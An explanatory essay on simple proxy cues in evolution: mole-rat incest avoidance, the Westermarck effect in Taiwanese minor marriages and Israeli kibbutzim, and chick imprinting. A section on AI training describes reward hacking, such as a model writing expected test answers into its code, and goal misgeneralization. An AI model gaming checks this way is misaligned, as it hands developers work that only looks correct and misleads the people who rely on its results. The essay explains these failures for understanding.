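# Simple proxy cues that reliably generalize in evolution, and what makes them robust

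## What is a proxy cue, and what does it mean for one to generalize?

Many animals act on a simple, observable sign in place of something important that they cannot perceive. Damaraland mole-rats, burrowing African rodents that live in family groups, avoid breeding with animals they grew up beside. In *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis*, Leedale, Vullioud and colleagues (2024) moved pups into foster colonies and paired them as adults. Unrelated foster-mates avoided breeding with each other, while brothers and sisters from separate colonies bred as readily as strangers.

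Growing up together is a *proxy cue*, an observable feature that a mechanism responds to in place of a *target* it cannot observe directly. The target here is genetic relatedness. In the wild, one rarely occurs without the other, because a mole-rat group is typically one breeding pair plus several generations of their offspring, and outsiders seldom join.

The experiment was small, with 31 captive pairs. Over nine months, none of the 16 females living with a familiar male had a litter, while all 15 living with an unfamiliar male had at least one. Relatedness had no detectable effect on the number of pups.

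### Why selection works through proxies

Relatedness matters to an animal's reproduction in at least two ways. Offspring of close kin are more likely to inherit the same harmful recessive gene from both parents, so mating with a sibling is costly. Helping a sibling, on the other hand, can pay. Biologists capture this with *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favor helping when

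$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ the benefit to the recipient (both in units of reproduction) and $r$ their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. So it pays to help a full brother if he gains more than twice what the help costs.

Nobody can see relatedness ($r$) directly. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, point out that a helper cannot tell from seeing a relative how much to help, or learn from later events whether she gave too much or too little. She can't rely on her family's guidance either. By Hamilton's rule, a sister should help her brother when the cost to her is less than half the benefit to him ($C < ½B$). But her help raises her brother's inclusive fitness whenever $½C < B$, and their mother's whenever $C < B$, so both should have evolved tendencies to push her to help more than is good for her own genes.

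Other targets are hidden in the same way. A foraging animal perceives a flavor and perhaps nausea some hours later, but it cannot perceive the toxicity itself. A newly hatched chick perceives a shape that moves and calls, but it cannot directly perceive that the shape is its mother. John, Caldwell and colleagues argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) that proxies are nearly unavoidable in any complex system that pursues a goal. Such a system has finite senses and computing power and cannot foresee every consequence of an action, but it still has to rank its options on some scale.

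### Why an animal cannot learn the core cues from scratch

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that an animal could not simply learn which cues indicate kinship, so the core cues must be specified in advance. Someone can learn that dark clouds predict rain because they later see whether it rains. To learn that a shared household predicts kinship, a child would need to check that cue against people whose kinship she already knew, but their kinship is exactly what she is trying to find out, and no later event reveals it.

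Two such cues have been proposed for recognizing human siblings. *Maternal perinatal association* means seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, a strong sign that the newborn is a sibling. A younger child wasn't alive to see this care given to an older sibling, so the proposed fallback is *co-residence duration*, the time two children live in the same household while receiving parental care.

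Selection can get around the labeling problem because it doesn't need labels. Suppose some individuals avoid mating with housemates and others avoid mating with people of the same height. If housemates are usually siblings, the first group leaves more healthy descendants, and the tendency spreads without any individual learning who is related to whom. Cosmides and Tooby describe this as an experiment that runs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations, so it can pick up statistical relationships too faint or too slow to show up in one lifetime.

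Selection fits a mechanism only to past conditions. These conditions are the mechanism's *ancestral environment*, which is better thought of as a statistical average over many generations than as a particular place. The *developmental environment* is the surroundings in which a young animal forms its preferences. A cue works when the developmental environment resembles the ancestral one in the relevant respect. Leedale and colleagues deliberately disrupted that resemblance by moving pups between colonies.

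The argument is a good one, but it proves less than it might seem to.

A proxy cue can leave plenty of room for learning. Mole-rats are born with something like the rule "don't mate with the animals you were reared with", and they learn from experience who those animals are, probably by smell. *Helping decisions and kin recognition in long tailed tits* (2020) gives the usual account of this learning. A young animal forms an internal template from features of itself, its kin or its surroundings, and later compares the individuals it meets with that template. The template often forms in a *sensitive period*, when experience has a much stronger effect than at other times in development. Mole-rat siblings separated at about ten days old later bred with each other, so whatever they had learned about each other by then did not stop them from mating. The sensitive period may not end early, though.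 Leedale and colleagues cite another experiment in which unrelated adult strangers spent two weeks in each other's presence without physical contact, and afterwards did not mate.

One built-in cue may also be enough for an animal to learn others. An animal that has identified a few relatives by shared rearing can learn what they look, sound or smell like and then recognize relatives it has never met, which biologists call phenotype matching. So the argument only rules out learning that starts without any built-in cue.

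Its force also depends on the target. Animals never get feedback about kinship, but they sometimes do about poison, since an animal that falls ill and recovers has learned something about its last meal. A venomous snake may kill an animal before it can learn, and some birds seem prepared for this danger. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* cites hand-reared motmots, tropical birds with no experience of snakes, that shied away from the image of a coral snake. Such preparation can be a *predisposition*, a bias in attention or approach that is present before the relevant experience, or *prepared learning*, a built-in readiness to connect some cues with some outcomes more easily than others. Either can be much less than a finished template.

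Cosmides and Tooby also draw a much broader conclusion, that a mind with only general-purpose learning mechanisms could not have evolved. Critics dispute this broader claim, but the point about kinship doesn't depend on it.

### Validity

The *validity* of a cue is how well it predicts its target in a given environment, expressed as a probability. The calculation below, which uses invented numbers, shows that validity depends on the environment as well as the cue.

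Suppose a tenth of the children in a band are a given child's siblings. Of her siblings, 95% grow up in her household; of the other children, 5% do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a child who grew up with her is her sibling:

$$P(\text{sibling} \mid \text{raised together}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 0.68$$

Now suppose that in another band families pool their childcare, so that half of the non-siblings grow up with her too:

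$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.50 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.545} \approx 0.17$$

The child follows the same rule and has the same feelings toward her housemates in both bands. Only the childcare arrangements differ, but that difference makes the cue a decent guide to kinship in the first band and a poor one in the second. Growing up together is 19 times as common among siblings as among non-siblings in the first band, and 1.9 times as common in the second. The cue's reliability also depends on family size. If the first band kept its household habits but siblings were one child in fifty instead of one in ten, the probability that a housemate is a sibling would drop to about 0.28.

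If non-siblings are unrelated to the child, a housemate's expected relatedness is about 0.34 in the first band (half of 0.68), so under Hamilton's rule selection favors helping when the benefit is more than roughly three times the cost. In the second band, expected relatedness is about 0.09, and the benefit has to be more than eleven times the cost. If selection had tuned a child's generosity to the first band, then in the second she would often help when the benefit was only about a quarter of what she needs to break even.

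Whether 0.17 is "too low" depends on what the cue is for. Biologists distinguish acceptance errors (treating non-kin as kin) from rejection errors (treating kin as non-kin), and one can do much more harm than the other. For example, mating with a sibling is much more harmful than passing over an unrelated housemate when other mates are available. The same cue could therefore be good enough for sexual aversion but far too weak for generosity.

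### Persistence and transfer

A valid cue is of little use if the preference it produces doesn't last. *Persistence* is how well a preference survives later experience and pressure. In an earlier mole-rat experiment that Leedale and colleagues cite, siblings who had spent five weeks apart readily mated. Growing up together had correctly marked them as siblings, but the aversion to mating it produced had lapsed. Such a lapse is sometimes harmless. According to *Kith or Kin?* (2020), a review of kin recognition in social birds by Leedale, Li and Hatchwell, parents and offspring in most bird species stop recognizing each other once the young are independent, by which time the parents have finished feeding them.

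A response to a cue can also persist when the cue isn't valid, as it did in the cross-fostering experiment. Eight of the 16 familiar pairs were kin, as were seven of the 15 unfamiliar pairs, so familiarity carried almost no information about relatedness in that sample. The avoidance still continued for nine months.

*Transfer* is how well the preference keeps serving its target when surroundings change. Many birds follow a rule that *Kith or Kin?* states as "treat anything in my nest as kin". The rule has high validity while the chicks are in the nest, since unrelated chicks seldom turn up there. It doesn't transfer at all once the chicks fledge and leave the nest, so parents that still need to find their own young then have to recognize them as individuals. The mole-rats' avoidance transferred better. The experimenters kept each animal alone for a day and then put the pair into a new tunnel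 system, where the animals still avoided their old companions. For the pairs that really were siblings, the avoidance still served its target there.

A preference can also persist but fail to transfer to new conditions. John and colleagues give sweetness as a proxy for nutrition, and the taste for it has outlasted the conditions in which sweet food was usually worth eating. Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a formerly reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice because the environment has changed.

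Saying that a cue "generalizes" could mean that it tracks its target across the many households or burrows of one environment, that the preference it produces lasts, or that this preference still does some good in a new environment. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, an aversion that lasts for decades may have formed toward the wrong person.

### Proxies in the training of AI systems

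Developers of AI systems also work through proxies, for much the same reason. A modern AI model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model learns from examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, and uses general data such as text from the internet. *Fine-tuning* is the later, smaller stages that shape the model's behavior. Some of these use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The *training curriculum* is the choice and order of the data, tasks and rewards. The data and tasks together make up the model's developmental environment.

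A program usually can't measure what developers want from a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$, the real quality of an output $y$ in response to an input $x$. Nobody observes $r^*$, so training uses a proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$ that developers build from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems, or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ ranks outputs in a different order from $r^*$. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a common setup in which a second model learns to imitate human preferences and assigns the reward, and the model in training often finds and exploits the second model's flaws. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a simpler example from programming, in which the developer wants correct code but rewards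 code that passes a set of tests, and the model writes the expected answers directly into the code.

The first of two important differences from the mole-rat is that training itself makes the proxy less valid. According to the survey, a high proxy reward goes with real quality early on, but the connection breaks as optimization drives the model toward stranger outputs. John and colleagues expect this wherever feedback depends on a proxy that can be raised without serving the goal. A mole-rat's littermate gains nothing by faking a shared upbringing, so nothing makes that cue less reliable. The nest rule of birds can be exploited, however, by cuckoos and other brood parasites that lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

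The second difference is that evolution involves one fewer proxy than AI training. Selection acts on reproduction itself, and only the animal's response relies on a cue. In AI training, the reward is already a proxy for what the developer wants, and the model may learn to respond to another feature that happened to accompany reward. John and colleagues compare an AI's training environment to an organism's ancestral one because each covers only a finite sample of the situations that may come later. When a model meets inputs that differ from its training data, which researchers call *distribution shift*, such a feature can stop accompanying what the developer wanted. If the model stays capable in the new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, the failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. This can happen even when the reward was correct on every training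 example.

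## Does growing up together produce lasting sexual aversion?

In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, proposed that people who live very closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with each other. He reasoned that inbreeding harms offspring, so ancestors who avoided it left more descendants. The instinct he proposed responded to a shared childhood and not to kinship itself, so it would also arise between unrelated children raised together. Researchers now call this aversion the *Westermarck effect*.

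Sigmund Freud held nearly the opposite view. He thought that a child's first sexual choice is normally incestuous, and that adults' disgust at incest hides a repressed attraction. Freud's side prevailed for half a century. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports that few scholars still took Westermarck seriously by 1920. Many social scientists explained the taboo by its social benefits, such as keeping the peace within families or encouraging alliances between families through marriage. Opinion swung back toward Westermarck from the late 1960s, mostly because of evidence from Taiwan and Israel.

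Westermarck also claimed that this aversion gave rise to the incest taboo. That claim could be false even if the aversion is real, and only the aversion matters to whether a shared childhood works as a proxy cue.

It is hard to tell from ordinary families whether growing up together produces lasting sexual aversion. A brother and sister usually share their genes, their childhood and a taboo, and any of these could explain their lack of interest in each other. A better test is to look at unrelated children who grow up together. Leedale and colleagues raised unrelated mole-rats together for this purpose. Researchers can't do the same with people, but two societies have raised unrelated children together for their own reasons.

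### Minor marriage in Taiwan

Until the mid-twentieth century, a family in most of China could find a wife for a son in two ways. In a *major marriage*, the parents waited until he was grown and arranged a match with a young woman he usually first met on the wedding day. In a *minor marriage*, they adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her in their home as his future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, recalls that when he began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had married in the minor way. A woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and raise her son's future wife instead. Many nursed the adopted girl themselves.

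Taiwan's Japanese colonial government kept unusually good records of these marriages. In 1905 its police interviewed every adult on the island, and from then on household and village heads had to report each birth, marriage, divorce and death within ten days. Wolf used these registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. When the girl had joined the household young, fertility was 40% lower than in major marriages and divorce was three times as likely. He also asked relatives and neighbors about the affairs of 551 women. They reported that women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to seek sex outside the marriage, though this is village gossip and deserves less weight.

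Major and minor marriages differed in much more than how early the couple met, so the comparison between them is easy to criticize. Adoption may have traumatized the girls, and families may have treated them worse than their own sons. Other critics, cited in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015), object that minor marriages had low status and drew ridicule. They also object that the children grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time of the wedding, so marrying meant breaking a taboo they had absorbed for years.

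A better comparison is between minor marriages that began at different ages, since all of them carried the low status. Wolf counted births to married women aged 15 to 45 and divided by the years they had been married.

| Wife's age when she met her future husband | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Years of marriage in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 23,284 |
| 1 | 197 | 4,966 |
| 2 | 210 | 3,524 |
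| 3 | 229 | 2,590 |
| 5 | 225 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 242 | 1,764 |
| 10 | 265 | 1,671 |
| 13 | 250 | 1,260 |
| 14 | 290 | 913 |

The rise is steepest over the first few years and is uneven later, where the data are thin. The figure of 290 at age 14 is weak evidence on its own, since ages 13 and 14 together average about 270. Wolf also tried an index that subtracts five births for every divorce, his rough guess at how many more children a divorced woman would otherwise have had. The gap is wider on that index, which rises from 122 at age 0 to 268 at age 14. He concludes that meeting before age ten dampens attraction, most strongly before age three.

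To find out whose age mattered, Wolf took wives who had arrived before their first birthday and sorted them by how old the boy had been at the time. The rate barely changed whether he had been one or seven, staying between 179 and 191, but it rose to 238 where he had been eight. Wolf argues that a schoolboy and a nursing baby don't really grow up together, but the samples for still older boys are small and their rates fall again.

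About 5% of the women in minor marriages had arrived before their husbands were born, some because the parents believed that adopting a girl would help them conceive a son. In these couples the husband was the baby when the two met. If the wife's age at that point were decisive, fertility would have risen with it, as it does in the table, but it didn't. The rate was 193 for wives who had been four or younger, close to the 180 for comparable couples in which the wife had been the baby. Wolf concludes that men and women are equally sensitive, and that the effect depends mainly on the younger partner's age when the two first meet.

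These unusual couples are also the best available answer to the critics. Trauma, harsh treatment and ridicule should have affected a girl adopted at three in much the same way whether or not her future husband had been born yet. But applying the table's rates to the same mix of ages predicts about 217 births per 1,000 years for wives who arrived before their husbands were born, and they had 193. This answer is not strong, because most of the gap comes from girls adopted at exactly three, whose rate was only 160. It also does not answer the taboo objection, since a girl who has been in the house since a boy's birth is, if anything, more of a sister to him.

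Fertility and divorce are also indirect measures of desire. Couples have fewer children for many reasons, and Wolf did not ask husbands and wives how they felt about each other because he believed people in that society would not have discussed it. Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so some sexual interest must have survived in most of them. Wolf's findings are better described as evidence of weakened attraction than of aversion.

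The anthropologist Justine McCabe found a similar result in Lebanon, where she studied men who married their father's brother's daughter, a cousin they had often grown up with. In one village, these marriages produced 23% fewer children than others and ended in divorce four times as often. However, cousins are kin, so inbreeding could account for some of the difference in the number of children.

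It is still unclear what exactly the cue is. Wolf considers three candidates, each of which would explain why the younger partner's age matters:

- Children everywhere drift into same-sex groups from about the third year, as the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby has argued. The younger partner is the last to drift away, so their age at meeting sets how long the two play together.
- The anthropologist Hill Gates suggested to Wolf that children nursed by the same woman come to smell alike, and that people avoid partners who smell like relatives. This would explain why the first two years count so much, but not why meeting after three has any effect.
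- Wolf's own proposal is that the younger child becomes attached to the older one as to a caregiver, and that attachment and caregiving both inhibit sexual interest.

These cues would misfire in different circumstances. On Gates's account, sharing a wet nurse would be enough to trigger the aversion, while on Maccoby's it would take years of play. Wolf notes that the registers could help distinguish between the two accounts, because they record infant deaths and adoptions and so indicate which adoptive mothers were probably nursing, but he adds that the task would be huge.

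### The kibbutzim

Kibbutzim are collective rural communities in Israel. Until the early 1980s, most raised children from birth in same-age groups. The children ate, bathed and slept together in a children's house under a trained caregiver, and spent two to four hours each afternoon with their parents.

The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised in peer groups in 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples came from the same peer group, and none of those had been together throughout their first six years of life. He concluded that peers acquire a sexual aversion to each other through a process that is complete by age six. He called it negative imprinting, the reverse of the process by which some young birds learn what a mate should look like.

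Fourteen couples cannot establish a cutoff at age six. Luo (2011) points out in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* that eight of the couples came together only after age six and 12 only after age three, so by Shepher's own logic the cutoff could just as well be three. Shepher also had not predicted a cutoff at six before he saw the data.

The low marriage rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fourteen marriages are 0.5% of the total, while Shepher calculated that about 4% would be expected in small groups. But the expected rate depends on how many other partners people could choose from, and most of these young adults went into the army, where they met many. Shor reports that when John Hartung reanalyzed the data in 1985 to account for those other partners, the observed rate was close to what chance would produce.

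Shepher also had to assume that nobody discouraged these matches. He believed that parents preferred them, but his evidence was one parent's joke about a boy found in a girl's bed. Several other researchers who studied the kibbutzim reported pressure against sex between peers, and one of them, Albert Rabin, compared it to the taboo between brother and sister. So the kibbutzim were less free of such a taboo than people often suppose. In Taiwan, by contrast, families pushed the couples together.

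Unlike Wolf and Shepher, Shor and Simchai asked people about their feelings. They interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had lived in the communal system from birth to at least age six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one peer, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Most of the rest were indifferent. Only two, both women, described anything like aversion. Very few had acted on the attraction, and just three reported consensual intercourse with a peer. The most common reason people gave for not acting on it was that they did not want to damage the group.

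These interviews are hard to reconcile with a strong form of Westermarck's hypothesis, but they only weakly test a milder one. The interviewers counted someone as attracted if even one peer had ever appealed to them, and the average interviewee had six peers of the opposite sex. The study also didn't compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders. One 24-year-old man said he had been mildly attracted to the girls in his group, somewhat less than to other girls, which is about what a modest Westermarck effect would produce. The interviewees were recruited through personal acquaintance, and many were recalling feelings from decades earlier. Shor and Simchai reply that kibbutz norms would have led people to hide attraction rather than invent it, which seems right.

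Their own explanation is social cohesion. In their statistical model, the odds of attraction were about 80 to 110 times higher in loosely knit groups than in close-knit ones. An estimate that large from 60 people is bound to be unstable. More importantly, interviewees from the groups coded as close-knit often compared their relationships to those of siblings. Westermarck would also have expected less attraction among people who felt that way, so the result doesn't favor either theory.

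Alexandra Maryanski, Stephen Sanderson and Raymond Russell objected in 2012 that many interviewees had grown up in a diluted version of the kibbutz. By the 1970s children in many communities slept at home, and most of the passionate quotations came from younger interviewees. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answered that they had excluded anyone who grew up sleeping at home. This addresses the objection about sleeping arrangements but doesn't settle why older interviewees reported less attraction. They had grown up with both less involved parents and much more puritanical rules about sex, and either could explain the difference.

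Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel used anonymous questionnaires to ask 49 people raised on kibbutzim how they would react to kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex peer. More years of living with a peer went with less attraction among men but more attraction among women. On a scale from −10 to 10, the men's average scores in the two samples were −2.05 and −1.39, with standard deviations of about 6 and 7. A typical man was slightly put off, but many were indifferent or attracted.

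Shor tries to reconcile the two studies and mostly succeeds. Lieberman and Lobel averaged a person's feelings over all peers, so several mild dislikes could hide one strong attraction, while Shor and Simchai treated one attraction as decisive. Lieberman and Lobel also asked adults about their current feelings, often years after the group had dissolved, when many may have been married to someone else. Shor and Simchai asked mainly about adolescence. The same people could therefore have given both sets of answers. Shor accepts that growing up together probably reduces attraction but denies that it eliminates attraction, and he allows that habituation alone might cause the reduction. He also concedes that Taiwan and Lebanon are cleaner tests in one respect, because families there wanted the marriages.

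### Siblings, the kinship index and backup cues

To get evidence from ordinary families, Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people about their siblings. They were testing a model in which the mind keeps a running estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, which they call the *kinship index*. In the model, one mechanism registers maternal perinatal association, another adds up co-residence duration, and a "kinship estimator" combines these inputs into the index, $KI_i$ for person $i$. The index then feeds two separate systems, one governing how much to help that person and the other how repellent sex with them seems.

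The estimator does not simply add the cues together. With $D_i$ for the years of co-residence, their verbal model comes to

$$KI_i = \begin{cases} \text{high} & \text{if the maternal cue is present} \\ g(D_i) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ rises with $D_i$. Co-residence is thus a backup cue, mainly for younger siblings. An older child who has seen her mother nursing a newborn has little to gain from counting the years.

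This predicts that years of living together should matter when younger siblings judge older ones, but not when older siblings judge younger ones. The researchers asked people how many favors they had done for a sibling in the past month, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought sex was between siblings in other families. When the maternal cue was absent, longer co-residence went with more help, more disgust and harsher moral judgment, to a similar degree. When the cue was present, help and disgust were high regardless of how long the siblings had lived together.

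The most complete test covered 128 pairs in which the respondent was the older sibling. The maternal cue correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 once the researchers controlled for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but only at 0.04 once they controlled for the maternal cue.

They also tested whether beliefs about relatedness explain these effects, since people usually know whether a brother is adopted. Co-residence still predicted most of the outcomes after they controlled for beliefs, while beliefs predicted few of them after they controlled for co-residence. Even among people who believed a sibling was a step-sibling or adopted, more years together went with more helping and more aversion. The preference seems to follow the cue even when the person knows the cue is wrong.

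These results are correlational and modest, since a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in helping. The researchers coded the maternal cue as present if the respondent had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a mother, but they didn't establish what respondents had actually seen. Women's disgust ratings were so close to the maximum that only the men's were usable. The pattern for helping has since replicated in samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, but the evidence on sexual aversion is much less consistent.

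The model could also explain why the early years seem to matter. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together predicted feelings better than the age at which co-residence began, which counts against a sensitive period. They suggest that the maternal cue may have made it look as if there were one. In Taiwan, a boy of three might have watched his mother nurse an adopted baby, the strongest available sign that the baby was his sister, which a boy whose future wife arrived at age six would not have seen. That would explain how a husband's feelings could depend on his wife's age at adoption, which Wolf found puzzling. It fits less well with the higher fertility of couples in which the boy had been eight when the girl arrived, since he would have watched the nursing too.

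Luo tested for a sensitive period more directly. Of the 1,163 Chinese undergraduates surveyed, he analyzed the 322 whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. They read a story about a brother and sister who share a home and begin sleeping together, and rated their discomfort and disgust. Luo expected that an age gap of under three years, which means closer contact in early childhood, would matter only for men without the maternal cue, and the results matched. Among 75 such men, those close in age to their sister averaged 9.85 for aversion and the others 7.15. Aversion did not differ significantly by age gap among the women or among men with younger sisters.

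Luo says himself that the result doesn't settle the question. A boy born two years after his sister may well have watched their mother care for her while she was still a toddler, which would be a late version of the maternal cue. Luo suggests studying orphans who grew up with older sisters but without any mother figure.

The expected effect has repeatedly failed to appear in women. Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, gave 140 women in France stories about consensual sex between relatives. Longer co-residence with a brother did not significantly predict disgust (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.09). Longer co-residence with a sister did (1.08, 1.02 to 1.14), although a sister poses no risk of inbreeding to a woman. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so this isn't evidence that sisters matter more than brothers.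 But this is the third sample, after Luo's women and the kibbutz women, in which living with a boy did not produce the expected effect. One possible reason is that most women are already so averse to incest that questionnaires cannot pick up differences. That would not explain the reversed result from the kibbutzim, where attraction to peers was well above the bottom of the scale.

In *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* (1993), Bevc and Silverman found that siblings who had been apart for more than a year before age six were more likely than other siblings to have attempted or completed intercourse or similar acts, but less likely to have engaged in milder sexual activity. They suggested that early contact may create a barrier to potentially reproductive sex without removing sexual interest. If so, growing up together would still help prevent inbreeding,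 since only intercourse can produce inbred children.

The newest study is larger and offers less support for lasting aversion. In an online survey of 1,863 adults with an opposite-sex sibling, Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, found that 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, beginning at about age ten on average. Rates were higher among half-siblings and step-siblings. Living in close proximity was associated with lower odds of contact when considered alone (odds ratio 0.83), but not after the researchers controlled for other factors (1.03). The maternal cue made no significant difference either way.

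The disappearance is weaker evidence against Westermarck's hypothesis than it seems, because the study controlled for disgust at sibling incest and sexual interest in the sibling. If growing up together works by lowering sexual interest, controlling for that interest removes the effect being tested. A further analysis found a small indirect effect of this kind. Much of the contact also took place in childhood, mainly out of curiosity or as part of games, and about half of it met the study's definition of coercion. Westermarck's hypothesis is about adult desire, so it has little bearing on childhood contact or coercion.

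### Persistence without validity

The sibling studies suggest which cues people may use, but the effects they find are small and never fully separate from those of kinship and taboo. The best evidence for a lasting effect still comes from Taiwanese marriages between people who grew up together. These couples were unrelated, so growing up together was a false cue of kinship, but it still produced a lasting lack of interest in each other, even though there was no inbreeding to prevent.

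The aversion lasted despite heavy pressure. The husband's parents had raised the girl so that she would give them grandsons, and divorce was a disgrace. Wolf doubts that the wives' reluctance alone could have kept fertility down, because they had so little power, and he infers that their husbands felt the aversion too.

The difference in fertility was large in evolutionary terms. Over thirty years of marriage, 185 births per 1,000 years comes to about 5.6 children, compared with about 8 for couples who met when the wife was ten. If weakened attraction explains the whole difference, the misplaced aversion reduced a couple's fertility by more than two children. A mechanism that produced less aversion under such conditions would have left them with more children.

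This evidence doesn't show how reliable the cue was in the environment that shaped it. As with the two imaginary bands, that depends on how often the children someone grew up with were really siblings. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) thinks it plausible that early human children often had close relationships with children of other mothers, and that siblings born many years apart may frequently have failed to develop much aversion. If he is right, even then the cue fairly often caused aversion between non-siblings and failed to cause it between siblings.

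Siblings in the kibbutzim are a case of the second kind, where the target was present but the cue was weak. Brothers and sisters of different ages lived in separate children's houses and saw much less of each other than of their peers. Yet they were far more averse to sex with each other than with their classmates, the opposite of what a shared-upbringing rule predicts. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), Lieberman and Lobel's respondents rated sex between siblings 3.76 and sex between classmates 8.86, and Shor and Simchai's interviewees drew the same contrast. Perhaps the afternoons siblings spent at their parents' home were enough for the maternal cue. Shor gives more weight to the incest taboo, which he says was just as powerful in the kibbutzim as elsewhere. But a taboo works through beliefs about who is a sibling, and his explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding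 that such beliefs add little once co-residence is known. Both could be right if people's moral judgments follow their beliefs while their desires follow the cue.

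## How does a newly hatched chick learn whom to follow?

Chicks, ducklings and goslings can walk and follow their mother soon after hatching. They learn which animal she is just by spending time near her, a process called *filial imprinting*. The proxy cue is roughly "the conspicuous thing I have been seeing since I hatched". Imprinting is much easier to study than sexual aversion between siblings, because an experimenter can hatch a chick in the dark, choose the first thing it sees and test it the next day.

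The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in 1935. He noticed that newly hatched greylag geese would follow their human keeper, but newly hatched curlews would not. He thought that curlews hatch with a schema of the right companion, while goslings have to form one from experience. Lorenz and others thought that imprinting, unlike ordinary learning, needs no reward, can happen only in a short critical period, and cannot be reversed.

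*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews the evidence for these claims. Imprinting does work without food or warmth, although seeing the object may itself be a kind of reward, since naive chicks learn to step on a pedal that makes such an object appear. The evidence supports only weaker forms of the other two claims.

### A coarse bias and a separate memory

In a typical experiment, a day-old chick spends an hour or two in a running wheel facing a rotating red box or blue cylinder, lit from inside. Later it can run toward either the object it saw or a new one. Researchers turn its choices into a preference score:

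$$\text{preference score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{approach to the familiar object}}{\text{approach to the familiar object} + \text{approach to the novel object}}$$

A score of 100 means the chick tried to approach only the familiar object, 0 means it tried to approach only the novel one, and 50 means no preference. The two objects should be about equally attractive before training. Untrained chicks slightly prefer a red light to a yellow one, for example, so a chick trained on red can seem to have learned more than it did.

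Chicks have inborn biases besides a liking for red. In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn exposed chicks to a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed jungle fowl (the wild ancestor of the chicken) or just white light. They tested the chicks' preference between box and fowl two hours later and a day later. Training shifted the preference toward the object a chick had seen, and this effect was about as large after a day as after two hours. But between the two tests, preferences in all three groups shifted toward the fowl, including among the chicks trained on the box.

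Chicks developed this liking for the fowl even if they had seen nothing, as long as something mildly disturbed them between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Two hours in a running wheel in the dark was enough. Chicks that sat quietly in a dark incubator did not develop it.

Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the stuffed fowl attracted the chicks. The chicks preferred an intact fowl to objects with no recognizable parts, such as a rotating box covered in small pieces of pelt, but not to a fowl with its wings, head, rump and legs in the wrong places. A head and neck alone attracted them as much as a whole bird. The head's species didn't seem to matter either, because the chicks liked a stuffed duck as much as the fowl, and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

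Chicks with no visual experience are also attracted to several kinds of motion, including the motion of a living animal's body and the movement of objects that start moving or change speed on their own (McCabe, 2019, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*).

This predisposition is too coarse to pick out a mother. Brian McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026) describes a *two-process theory*, in which the predisposition only brings the chick to something animate with a head and neck, and a separate learning process then stores the features of whatever the chick finds there. Two findings support this separation. Damage to the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small region of the chick's forebrain, wipes out a learned preference for a colored box but only partly removes a preference for a stuffed fowl. A neurotoxin that impairs imprinting also leaves the predisposition intact.

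A bias that draws chicks to polecats can still be a reliable guide, depending on which animals are usually nearby. McCabe suggests that it appears when a chick is mildly stressed, for instance because it is alone, and that it is useful if there are more chickens around than predators. A more exact template might not help a chick whose own parent was missing, and there may be a limit to how exact a template can be when it develops without visual experience. These arguments concern what would be useful and are not based on measurements of what lost chicks meet in the wild.

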